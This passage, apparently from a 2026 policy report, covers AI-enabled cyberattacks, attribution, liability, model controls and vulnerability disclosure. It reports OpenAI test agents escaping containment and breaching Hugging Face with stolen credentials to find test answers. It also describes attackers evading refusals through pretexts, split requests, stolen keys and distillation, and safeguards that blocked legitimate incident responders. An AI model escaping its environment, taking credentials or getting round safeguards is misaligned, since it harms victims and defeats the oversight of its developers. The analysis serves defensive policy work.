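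Identifying the students doesn't establish whether they worked for the Chinese government. They collected material that matched the state's intelligence priorities and scanned foreign government networks, but they concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. They could have been contractors, recruits showing what they could do, or freelancers hoping to sell the results. As with i-Soon, this uncertainty protects the state more than the individuals.

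Developers' records can also lead investigators to the wrong person. If an attacker steals a company's access key and uses it to run an agent, the activity appears under that company's name. Anthropic lists this "cover" as one reason criminals want such keys. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners, so anyone who blamed the account holders would have been accusing victims of the theft.

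A careful developer can often notice the mismatch, because a retailer has no obvious reason to attack a political party. But the developer has no records when the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine. As more criminals learn how developers catch people, the records will probably become less useful against competent criminals but remain useful against careless ones, who may still be most of the problem.

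### Hours to attack, months or years to respond

ShinyHunters is a loose criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates using Claude. In one case, they started with a single stolen developer token and gained full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In another, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

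Governments take much longer to respond. The table gives the time from when each attack became apparent to the main American responses.

| Attack | Public attribution | Sanctions | Criminal charges made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 (North Korea) | 25 days | 39 days | 3 years and 9 months |
| WannaCry ransomware, May 2017 (North Korea) | 7 months | 16 months | 16 months |
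| NotPetya malware, June 2017 (Russia) | Nearly 8 months | Nearly 9 months | 3 years and 4 months |

Ordinary criminals can also wait years for a verdict. Sébastien Raoult, a French member of ShinyHunters, took part in thefts in 2020 and 2021. Moroccan police arrested him in 2022, and an American judge sentenced him to three years in prison in January 2024.

Some of this delay is political. ORF America, a think tank, points out that governments treat public attribution as a political tool and may decide not to name a state they have identified. They may want to protect a source, avoid a diplomatic dispute or wait for allies to join them. Attribution in the Sony case took less than four weeks because the US government had good intelligence and wanted to name the attacker publicly.

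No sanction could arrive in time to stop a three-hour attack, but the threat of one can deter attackers who expect it to come eventually. Delay still gives a gang time to do more damage. A gang that attacked a new company every week would reach about 70 victims in the 16 months it took the US to charge someone over WannaCry. If the attacks made enough money, the gang might decide they were worth the risk of prison.

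North Korea's record suggests that slow attribution isn't the main obstacle to deterrence. In February 2025 the FBI took only five days to blame the country for stealing about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. By then, the United States had been naming, sanctioning and charging North Korean hackers for a decade. They might have stolen even more without those measures, but a government that is already under heavy sanctions and needs the money has little reason to stop.

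### An unidentified agent at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an accident in OpenAI's testing, not misuse. During a hacking exercise with some safeguards switched off, the models escaped their test environment to look for the answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might store. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". For the first week, however, Hugging Face was in the same position as any victim of misuse, because it had an AI agent in its systems and didn't know whose it was.

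*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's own reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The earliest actions took place outside Hugging Face, and the agents compromised its systems from 11 July. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026), the agents stopped on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access.

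Hugging Face made the intrusion public three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it had closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed the police. The company still did not know which model had powered the attack, or whether it was a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one.

OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity by agents in its research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and found the same account in its own investigation. The next day, OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

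Hugging Face contained the intrusion a week before either company knew its source. To do so, it needed to know how the agents had got in and which credentials they had taken, and it could learn both from its own systems. Attribution later let OpenAI shut down the tests and the models and warn the owners of other accounts that the agents had used. It also exposed OpenAI to lawsuits.

OpenAI was in a far better position to identify the culprit than an outside investigator, since it owned the machines and had the agents' logs. In its technical report, OpenAI says that a monitoring tool had already flagged the agents' behaviour on 27 June, but that the staff on duty advised that the test did not have to stop. The company accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signs. An organisation can evidently lose track of its own agents, which suggests that governments will struggle to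 track agents run by others.

The agent's sophistication was a useful clue in this case. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so capable. An agent's ability may reveal something about the model behind it, even if it no longer reveals much about the person using it. But many people can use the same model, so a good guess about the developer usually wouldn't identify the attacker.

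A wrong guess about who was responsible could have been dangerous. Schneier, a security specialist, expects that the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. During the week when nobody knew the source, a government that wanted to blame China could have pointed to the scale and skill of the attack. If an accident can look exactly like an attack, a state has a strong reason to investigate before it retaliates, even if the delay makes its threats less frightening.

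The case was also easier than most because OpenAI admitted responsibility and offered to compare notes, which a criminal would not have done. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends reading the company's early account sceptically, since a story about a dangerously capable model is also good advertising. The matching credentials still make the central claim hard to doubt, because Hugging Face had replaced them before OpenAI got in touch.

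### Why a company may ignore the threat of paying

Even if investigators can identify a careless company, the prospect of a lawsuit may not make it more careful. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) compares liability, which makes people pay after they cause harm, with safety regulation, which tells them what to do beforehand. He finds that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

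Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because each can choose the precautions that suit its business. If a company couldn't pay damages or would probably never face a claim, regulation works better, since a rule applies whether or not anyone sues. Regulation imposes costs continuously, while liability imposes them only after harm occurs. But lawsuits are expensive. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the legal process costs at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives.

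Suppose a firm rents out AI agents for security testing. Each year, there is a 5% chance that a customer will use one to cause a $10 million loss. Spending $200,000 a year on checking customers would reduce that chance to 1%. The expected annual loss would fall from $500,000 to $100,000, so the checks would prevent $400,000 in expected losses at a cost of $200,000. If the firm always had to pay for the damage, it would pay for the checks.

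Now suppose the firm has only a 20% chance of being held liable, because the victim might never learn which service the attacker used or might lose in court. The checks still prevent $400,000 of expected damage, but they save the firm only $80,000, so it does better by not buying them. Strangers then bear most of the risk. The firm would need at least a 50% chance of being held liable for the checks to pay for themselves.

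Late payment weakens deterrence less than a low chance of having to pay at all. If the firm were certain to pay but only after five years, and it discounted future costs by 10% a year, the checks would save it about $248,000 in today's money, so it would still buy them. For a solvent company that plans ahead, a slow but reliable court is therefore a better deterrent than a quick one that rarely finds the right defendant. A start-up that might not exist in five years is less likely to be deterred by a payment that far off.

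Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses the general problem in a formula. A company that faces liability chooses its spending on precautions, *x*, to make the following sum as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company spends more, and *q* is the chance that someone sues it successfully. The last term is the smaller of the harm, *h*, and the company's assets, *y*, because it can't pay more than it has. Society would want the company to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The company spends too little if *q* is below one or if its assets are smaller than the harm.

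Higher damages could make up for a low chance of liability, but only if the firm has the money to pay them. If courts hold the firm liable in only one case out of five, making it pay five times the loss, or $50 million, would restore the full $400,000 incentive. With that 20% chance of liability, the firm would need assets of at least $25 million before the checks were worth buying. A firm with $4 million would not buy them even if it were certain to be held liable, since they would save it only $160,000.

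A rule that required the checks would avoid both problems, but it would also apply to firms that don't need them. For a service whose customers pose a tenth of the risk, the same $200,000 would prevent only $40,000 of expected damage. Shavell concludes that combining regulation and liability is usually best. Regulation sets a minimum that is lower than it would be without liability, and the threat of lawsuits leads riskier companies to do more. If companies are too likely to escape liability or too poor to pay, the threat adds nothing, and only the rule makes them take precautions.

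### The four tests applied

The table applies Shavell's tests to the parties who might have to answer for an attack.

| | Knowledge of the risk | Ability to pay | Chance of escape | Cost of pursuing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Complete, for an attack they order | High, but victims can rarely sue | High, unless another government chooses to act | Intelligence work and diplomatic conflict |
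| Criminals | Good, though the agent may surprise them | Usually low | High if they live somewhere that won't extradite them | Long investigations across borders |
| Operators | Good knowledge of their customers, less of the model | Often low | Moderate, since a victim must find out which service the attacker used | High compared with what a small firm could pay |
| Developers | Best knowledge of the model, less of each customer | High for the largest, but not unlimited | Moderate to high, because others stand between them and the victim | Long cases with expert witnesses, though one can affect many users |

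Shavell's theory fits states and criminals poorly because it is about accidents, which an operator would prefer to avoid. A thief profits from the harm, so the expected penalty has to exceed the expected gain to deter him. If a criminal expects to make $500,000 from an attack and has a 2% chance of being caught, the punishment would have to be worse than losing $25 million. At a 20% chance, it would only have to be worse than losing $2.5 million. Catching more criminals is therefore more promising than threatening them with longer sentences. AI agents also reduce the cost of each attack, so governments may have to catch more criminals to maintain the same deterrent.

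A government can deter another state if it controls something that state wants, such as trade or access to banks. This may work against a state that depends on the goodwill of its victims' allies, at least for attacks that cause visible damage, but it is much less likely to stop quiet spying.

Operators are the clearest case for regulation because a small company can cause far more damage than it can pay for and then close down. Shavell discusses one possible answer, vicarious liability, which makes a party with some control over the injurer pay as well. A developer that could be liable for its operators' carelessness would have a reason to check them before selling them access, just as it checks applicants for verified access.

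Developers are the best candidates for liability. They know more about their models than any regulator does, they can't easily disappear, and the largest can pay for the damage from all but the most catastrophic attacks. But liability gives them little incentive to prevent misuse if victims can't connect an attack with a model. Because developers hold much of the evidence, liability on its own also gives them a reason to record less.

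### Using responsibility to prevent attacks

Responsibility can help with prevention if companies know in advance what they have to do to avoid blame, which a standard of care can set out. Suppose the law made the firm in the example liable only if it had skipped the $200,000 checks. Buying the checks would then remove its whole liability, so the firm would buy them if the chance of being held liable were at least 40%, instead of 50%. Shavell's 2008 article adds that companies may take too much care when courts judge it unpredictably. An AI developer might respond by refusing to serve small security firms or by blocking harmless work.

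The disadvantage of negligence is that a company that meets the standard can ignore the remaining risk. Even after the checks, the firm's customers would cause an expected $100,000 of damage a year, and the firm would not count that damage when deciding whether to open a second service. Strict liability would make the firm count it. This is a reason to consider strict liability for the riskiest services, such as agents that carry out attacks with few restrictions, and ordinary negligence for the rest.

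A safe harbour makes the standard more certain by protecting companies that follow a published list of precautions. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018, which gives businesses that follow a recognised security framework a defence if they are sued for failing to protect personal data. A similar law for operators of AI agents could require them to verify customers, monitor whole sequences of requests and act promptly on warnings. The list would have to be updated at least once a year, or it would protect companies whose precautions were no longer adequate. Developers should not write the list alone, since they would be tempted to include only what they already do.

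Insurance can help when a firm couldn't pay for the harm it caused. If the law required the firm to carry $10 million of cover, victims could collect from the insurer even if the firm went bankrupt. An insurer that could verify the firm's precautions would also charge less for good ones. If liability were certain and the insurer added no profit margin, the yearly premium would be $500,000 without the precautions and $100,000 with them, so the firm would have the right incentive however little money it had. But insurance doesn't solve the problem of firms escaping liability. If the firm were held liable in only one case out of five, the premiums would be $100,000 and $20,000, and the precautions would again save it only $80,000 a year.

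Insurers must also be able to see what a company does, or it may become careless once it is covered. They worry, too, about attacks that hit thousands of customers at once. After NotPetya, the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, some of whom refused to pay because they regarded the attack as an act of war. The dispute lasted until 2024, even though a court had sided with Merck. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. A victim's compensation can therefore depend on who is judged to be behind the attack, and AI agents may have made that judgment less certain.

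Record-keeping requirements address the chance of escaping liability more directly. If better records raised the firm's chance of being held liable from 20% to 60%, the checks would save it $240,000, so it would buy them. The records would need to show which account controlled an agent, what instructions the agent received and which outside systems it contacted. The EU AI Act will require companies to keep logs for high-risk AI systems for at least six months. Six months would have been too short for any of the criminal charges in the table of government responses, unless investigators had asked the company to preserve the logs.

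Because agents' records are so sensitive, a reasonable compromise would be to keep basic connection records for several years and full conversations for a much shorter time. Once a victim reports an attack, companies should have to preserve these records and search them. When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July to ask about its own data, OpenAI's systems already held much of the evidence that its agents were responsible.

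## Do controls on models prevent attacks or move them elsewhere?

A developer's refusal to help an attacker protects potential victims only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. Supporters of controls accept that some attackers will switch to another model or tool, but argue that the alternatives are less capable or harder to use, and that even a few months' delay gives defenders time to fix their systems. Critics reply that attackers switch easily and that refusals mostly affect honest users.

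Both sides include companies with something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI charge for access to closed models, whose files stay on servers they control. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, presented GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as a challenge to the restricted release of Mythos. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai argued open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. Saxe worries more about criminals than about small teams, arguing in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run agents could help criminals with many parts of an attack at once.

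### What blocked attackers do

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report contains some of the best evidence that controls work. It describes cyber operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models in every case. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which are more capable but have much stricter cyber safeguards.

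The safeguards may have made Fable so unhelpful that attackers preferred a weaker model that would do what they asked. But some may have used Fable without Anthropic noticing. Attackers had little opportunity to use either Fable or Mythos, since Fable 5 was on general release for just over two of the nine months and Mythos was never generally released.

A count of zero is weaker evidence when monitoring is poor. Suppose five groups had used Fable for attacks. If Anthropic had an 80% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, it would miss all five only 0.03% of the time. With a 30% chance, it would miss all five about 17% of the time. The 30% figure may be closer to the truth for the most skilled groups, because people who can get past Fable's classifiers are probably also good at avoiding detection.

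A case involving Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu) is more informative because Anthropic saw both the failed attempt on one model and the move to others. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to extract Fable's cyber skills to train its own model, and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai employees then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

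Limits on access have also held up against at least one determined group. Russian-speaking criminals tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt failed. However, the private forum group reportedly got into Mythos Preview in April.

Other developers have described users who kept trying the same service after a refusal. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its models had refused Russian-speaking criminals' direct requests for malicious code, and that the criminals then asked for harmless-looking pieces they could assemble themselves. The Gemini user who posed as a hacking contestant also tried again after a refusal. These cases suggest that many blocked users try a different request or pretext before they switch to another model. But once a company bans someone, it usually can't see what they do next, so its reports will tend to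 miss attacks that move elsewhere.

### Stolen keys and free tools

Attackers can get around a ban by stealing another customer's access key. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. The Russian-speaking group tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over keys to several developers' models, then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. Microsoft had already sued a group in late 2024 that had used customers' stolen keys to reach OpenAI models on Microsoft's service and produce harmful images.

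Anthropic also describes a market in which brokers sell stolen keys to resellers, who replace each key when it stops working. One group of resellers sold customers cheap "Claude" access, but secretly sent their requests to a different model and stole their real Claude logins.

A stolen key gets an attacker past bans and identity checks, but the requests still go through the developer's classifiers. Key theft therefore weakens controls on who may use a model more than controls on what the model will do. The exception is a verified customer's key, which comes with weaker safeguards. Anthropic therefore has good reason to require members of its lowest verified tier to change their keys at least weekly. This rule would have cut a three-week theft to one week at most, unless the thief could also steal the replacement key.

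Attackers also no longer have to build their own scaffolding, though Klein called building it the hardest part of the GTG-1002 campaign. Several groups in Anthropic's report used PentAGI, a free framework for security testing, or tools derived from it. If a free framework works with several models, an attacker who loses access to one can switch to another without rebuilding the whole operation.

### Copying closed models

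Controls on closed models can also affect how good the alternatives become, because developers can train those alternatives on a closed model's answers. This technique, called distillation, is normal when the closed model's owner agrees, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude covertly through networks of fake accounts. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

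These are a company's accusations against its competitors, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of a model's cyber ability came from copying. Anthropic reports that in its experiments, distillation helped a model gain dangerous abilities even when the copied answers contained little related material. It also says Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. If Anthropic is right, blocking cyber requests can't fully stop others from copying cyber skills, because general reasoning ability also helps with hacking.

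Copying may still have limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was so much worse than American models at writing exploits. That would fit Zhipu's experience, since Fable's safeguards protect the hardest cyber skills most strictly.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding a closed model that performed about as well as an open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It used 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in programs, and simulated networks that a model had to attack from beginning to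 end. Attacking one of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Other measurements give similar results. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, ran its own tests of GLM-5.2. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks in December, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

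| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| The Last Ones (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber evaluations (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index (Barry) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
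| Three new networks (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, files published November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 5 months |

The December result is striking because Mythos 5 was one of two models the US government had ordered Anthropic in June to keep from foreigners. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that, on a small corporate network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to show which is better, but anyone can now download a model that performs about as well in these tests as one that Anthropic offers only to vetted users.

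The gap also depends on the task. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also asked the models to write working exploits for 41 known vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41. An open-weight model could therefore be quite useful for breaking into a neglected network and still be poor at the hardest exploits.

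Later open-weight models have reduced that weakness. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself. Independent researchers at Epoch AI also got it to produce working exploits for Firefox. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model had completed any task in Irregular's suite of long attack scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

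Closed models have also continued to improve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

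None of these networks had people defending them, so a model that succeeds in the tests might fail against a well-defended company. This limitation matters less for attacks on the many organisations that have nobody monitoring their networks.

### Are the alternatives more expensive?

Controls on models may do less to raise attackers' financial costs than is often claimed, because some open-weight models are cheap to use. AISI estimated in July that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and just over $1 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. The DeepSeek model was less capable, but an attacker can afford many failures at that price. In AISI's December tests, each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

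For attackers, the more important drawbacks of switching models are lower ability and extra work. A large open-weight model needs powerful computers, and an attacker who rents them leaves payment and connection records with the provider. Those records reveal less than the conversations that the developer of a closed model can read, but they might still help investigators.

Attackers who switch models also face far fewer refusals. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that all failed against protected Claude models. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks, even without such techniques. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a similar result for GLM-5.2 from SaferAI, a non-profit.

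Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company also held back the model's files for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. This gave some defenders a short head start, but users can remove or bypass the safeguards once they have the files.

### How many attacks do controls prevent?

The number of attacks that controls block can overstate the harm they prevent, because blocked attackers may switch to another model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers plan 100 equally harmful attacks with a closed model, and the developer's controls stop 60. If 48 of the 60 blocked attackers switch to an open-weight model that is 70% as effective, their attacks do as much harm as 33.6 of the original ones. The controls have then prevented the harm of about 26 attacks.

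In general, if controls stop *B* attacks, a share *s* of the blocked attackers switch, and the substitute is *e* times as effective as the original, the harm averted is:

*B* × (1 − *s* × *e*)

The table shows the result for 60 blocked attacks as the substitute improves. The last column shows a case in which switching has also become easier, so 95% of blocked attackers switch.

| Effectiveness of the substitute | Attacks' worth of harm averted if 80% switch | If 95% switch |
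|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 32 |
| 70% | 26 | 20 |
| 90% | 17 | 9 |
| 100% | 12 | 3 |

Even with a perfect substitute, the controls prevent some attacks because a few people give up. These are probably the least committed attackers, who might not have done much damage. Assuming that all attacks are equally harmful therefore overstates how much harm the controls prevent.

The right value for *e* depends on the attacker. In July, Kimi K3 got about 60% as far through The Last Ones as the best American models, but it completed the network in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven. *e* was close to zero for a spy who wanted a new browser exploit, but it may be close to one for a criminal who steals passwords and looks for unpatched systems. Anthropic found that none of the operations in its September report relied on a completely new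 kind of attack, so many of them might have worked with a model several months behind.

Controls can become more valuable while the public becomes less safe, even if the gap between closed and open-weight models stays at five months. Suppose both kinds of model improve so much that every attack does twice the damage. Controls would then prevent as much harm as 53 of the original attacks would have caused, up from 26, but the harm they fail to prevent would also double, from 74 to 147.

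The delay helps most if defenders use it to repair flaws. If vetted companies used their early access to repair half of the flaws that the open-weight model would later exploit, the model's effectiveness might fall from 70% to 35%. The same controls would then avert the harm of about 43 attacks. Supporters therefore have a stronger case for controls as a way to give defenders time for repairs than as a permanent barrier.

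### What refusals cost defenders

Controls can also push honest users to other models. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July, its staff wanted to analyse the attack with AI models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that the safeguards on the American models blocked these requests. Hugging Face complained that they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", and used GLM 5.2 on its own machines instead.

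Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*, reports that the refusals complicated the early response. Hugging Face could still respond because it had the skill and equipment to run a large model itself, which also kept evidence containing stolen credentials off another company's servers. A rural hospital in the same position would probably have had no substitute ready, and Hugging Face wouldn't have had one either if governments had managed to suppress open-weight models.

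Refusals also interrupt routine work. In April 2026, Anthropic's safeguards stopped the security specialist Graham Helton from studying new configuration options in Git, a common tool for managing code. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes joining the company's verification programme a few days later. The model then wrote ransomware for him, although the programme's terms forbade it. One user's experience can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a system can block a harmless request and allow a dangerous one. Anthropic has since reorganised the programme and tightened its checks.

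OpenAI's tests of its access tiers give a better idea of what professional testers lose, since its models completed almost none of the advanced requests outside the higher tier. Most of these requests were for tasks that attackers also want help with, so the results are poor evidence of how often the models refuse to explain malware to a hospital's IT staff.

Supporters of controls reply that verified access solves most of this problem. That is a good argument for planned work, since a security team can apply before it needs the model, but in an emergency approval may come too late. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier within two days, which is about as long as OpenAI's agents spent in Hugging Face's systems. A company that applied at the start of a similar intrusion might not get an answer until it was over. ShinyHunters affiliates took over a victim's cloud systems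 in three hours, far less than the two-day target.

Faster emergency approvals would help, but attackers would pretend to have emergencies. GTG-1002's operators already posed as security testers. Confirming that a hacked company exists is easy, but an intruder who controls its email could apply in its name. It would be safer to approve essential services in advance, test their access every few months, and let them call on a security firm that is already verified. Larger organisations could also keep an open-weight model ready on machines that an intruder can't reach from the main network.

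The displacement calculation should also include the harm that controls do by slowing defenders down. Suppose refusals slow defenders enough to add the harm of five attacks. Controls that avert the harm of 26 attacks still have a net benefit of 21. But if the substitute became just as good and 95% of blocked attackers switched to it, the controls would avert the harm of only three attacks and do more harm than good. A developer should therefore relax particular blocks as the same help becomes freely available, as Anthropic did when it let all Fable users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

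### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Better data could replace most of the invented numbers. Independent testers could measure how many attacks controls stop by running realistic campaigns against test networks from ordinary accounts, without warning the developer's monitoring staff. If the staff caught 45 of 50 campaigns on Fable, a report of no misuse on that model would be much stronger evidence than it is now that attackers weren't using it.

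Counting the blocked attackers who switch to another model is harder. Developers could share the payment details and network addresses of banned accounts with a trusted organisation, which could count how many reappear at another company within, say, 90 days. This would miss everyone who moved to an open-weight model on a private machine. To fill that gap, investigators would have to record which model an attacker used whenever seized servers or abandoned scaffolding reveal it. Yearly breach studies such as Verizon's could then publish the totals.

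Researchers could compare the number of attacks made with different models before and after a large developer tightens its safeguards. If attacks with that developer's models fell and attacks with open-weight models rose by about as much, the controls would mostly have moved attacks to other models. If the total number of attacks fell below its earlier trend, the controls would have prevented some. One comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because models and defences change at the same time, but several developers tighten their safeguards every year, so researchers could repeat it.

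Researchers could measure how effective the substitutes are by giving teams of equal skill either a closed model with its normal safeguards or an open-weight one, and having them attack a network that people are defending. Developers could also test their models on a fixed set of defensive tasks, such as analysing malware or reconstructing a break-in, and publish how often they refuse ordinary and verified accounts. Running the same tasks on GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would show whether defenders who switch to avoid refusals get worse help.

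## Can defenders repair software faster than agents exploit it?

Controls on models can delay attacks, but defenders still have to use that time to repair software. Someone has to find a flaw, confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who then write and release a patch. Every user then has to install it. An attacker who learns of the flaw before a hospital installs the patch can use it against that hospital. In the invented case of the stolen patient records, the maintainers had released a patch, but the hospital had put off installing it for five weeks.

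AI has sped up the first step, finding flaws, much more than the others. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from May, Anthropic said that software security was now limited by how quickly people could check, report and patch the flaws that models find.

### Why a patch can help attackers

Security researchers follow a convention called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and keeps the details secret until a deadline, traditionally 90 days. The secrecy gives the maintainers time to write a patch, and the deadline discourages them from putting it off. If a patch comes out early, the finder usually gives users about 45 days to install it before publishing the details.

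That extra wait is useful only if the patch doesn't reveal the flaw. A patch changes particular lines of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the mistake was and try to work out how to exploit it. Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that models have made this so fast that defenders should assume attackers can exploit a flaw almost as soon as its patch appears. Silvanovich works for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software.

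Flaws are also harder to keep secret before a patch exists, because people with similar models tend to find the same ones. If an attacker has a 1% chance each day of independently finding a flaw that a researcher has already reported, the chance of finding it is about 26% within 30 days and 60% within 90 days.

Project Zero has therefore dropped its extra waiting period after a patch. It now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, and will shorten this deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces a faster change, to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from January 2027, with more time for systems that are hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The company already aims for seven days when attackers are using a flaw.

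Software companies told Project Zero that abruptly shortening its disclosure deadline could backfire. Maintainers might fix a minor flaw that has a deadline before a more serious one that doesn't, and those who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Attackers would then learn about an unfixed flaw when it was published. A shorter deadline also wouldn't make a hospital install the patch sooner, so Silvanovich wants software companies to speed up installation or find other protections, such as temporarily switching off the faulty part of a program.

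### What Glasswing found and what maintainers repaired

Besides giving vetted partners access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. These publish their code for anyone to use, and many depend on volunteers. The table shows the results Anthropic reported on 22 May 2026.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 | |
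| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% of suspected flaws |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 | 28% of those rated high or critical |
| Found to be real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | Includes some that nobody had checked |
| Patched | 75 | 14% of serious flaws reported |

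The 14% is a fairer measure of maintainers' work than the 0.3% repair rate found by dividing the last number by the first, because the first number includes thousands of flaws that maintainers had never heard of. The earlier drops mostly reflect how many people Anthropic and its contractors had available to check the findings and write reports. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and the 530 include 175 that only the model had rated as serious. People confirmed the model's severity rating in 62% of the cases they checked, so the true number of serious flaws reported was probably somewhat lower than 530.

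Anthropic gave three reasons why so few flaws had been patched. Most of the 90-day deadlines were still some way off, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but an average taken so early would mostly cover the quickest repairs.

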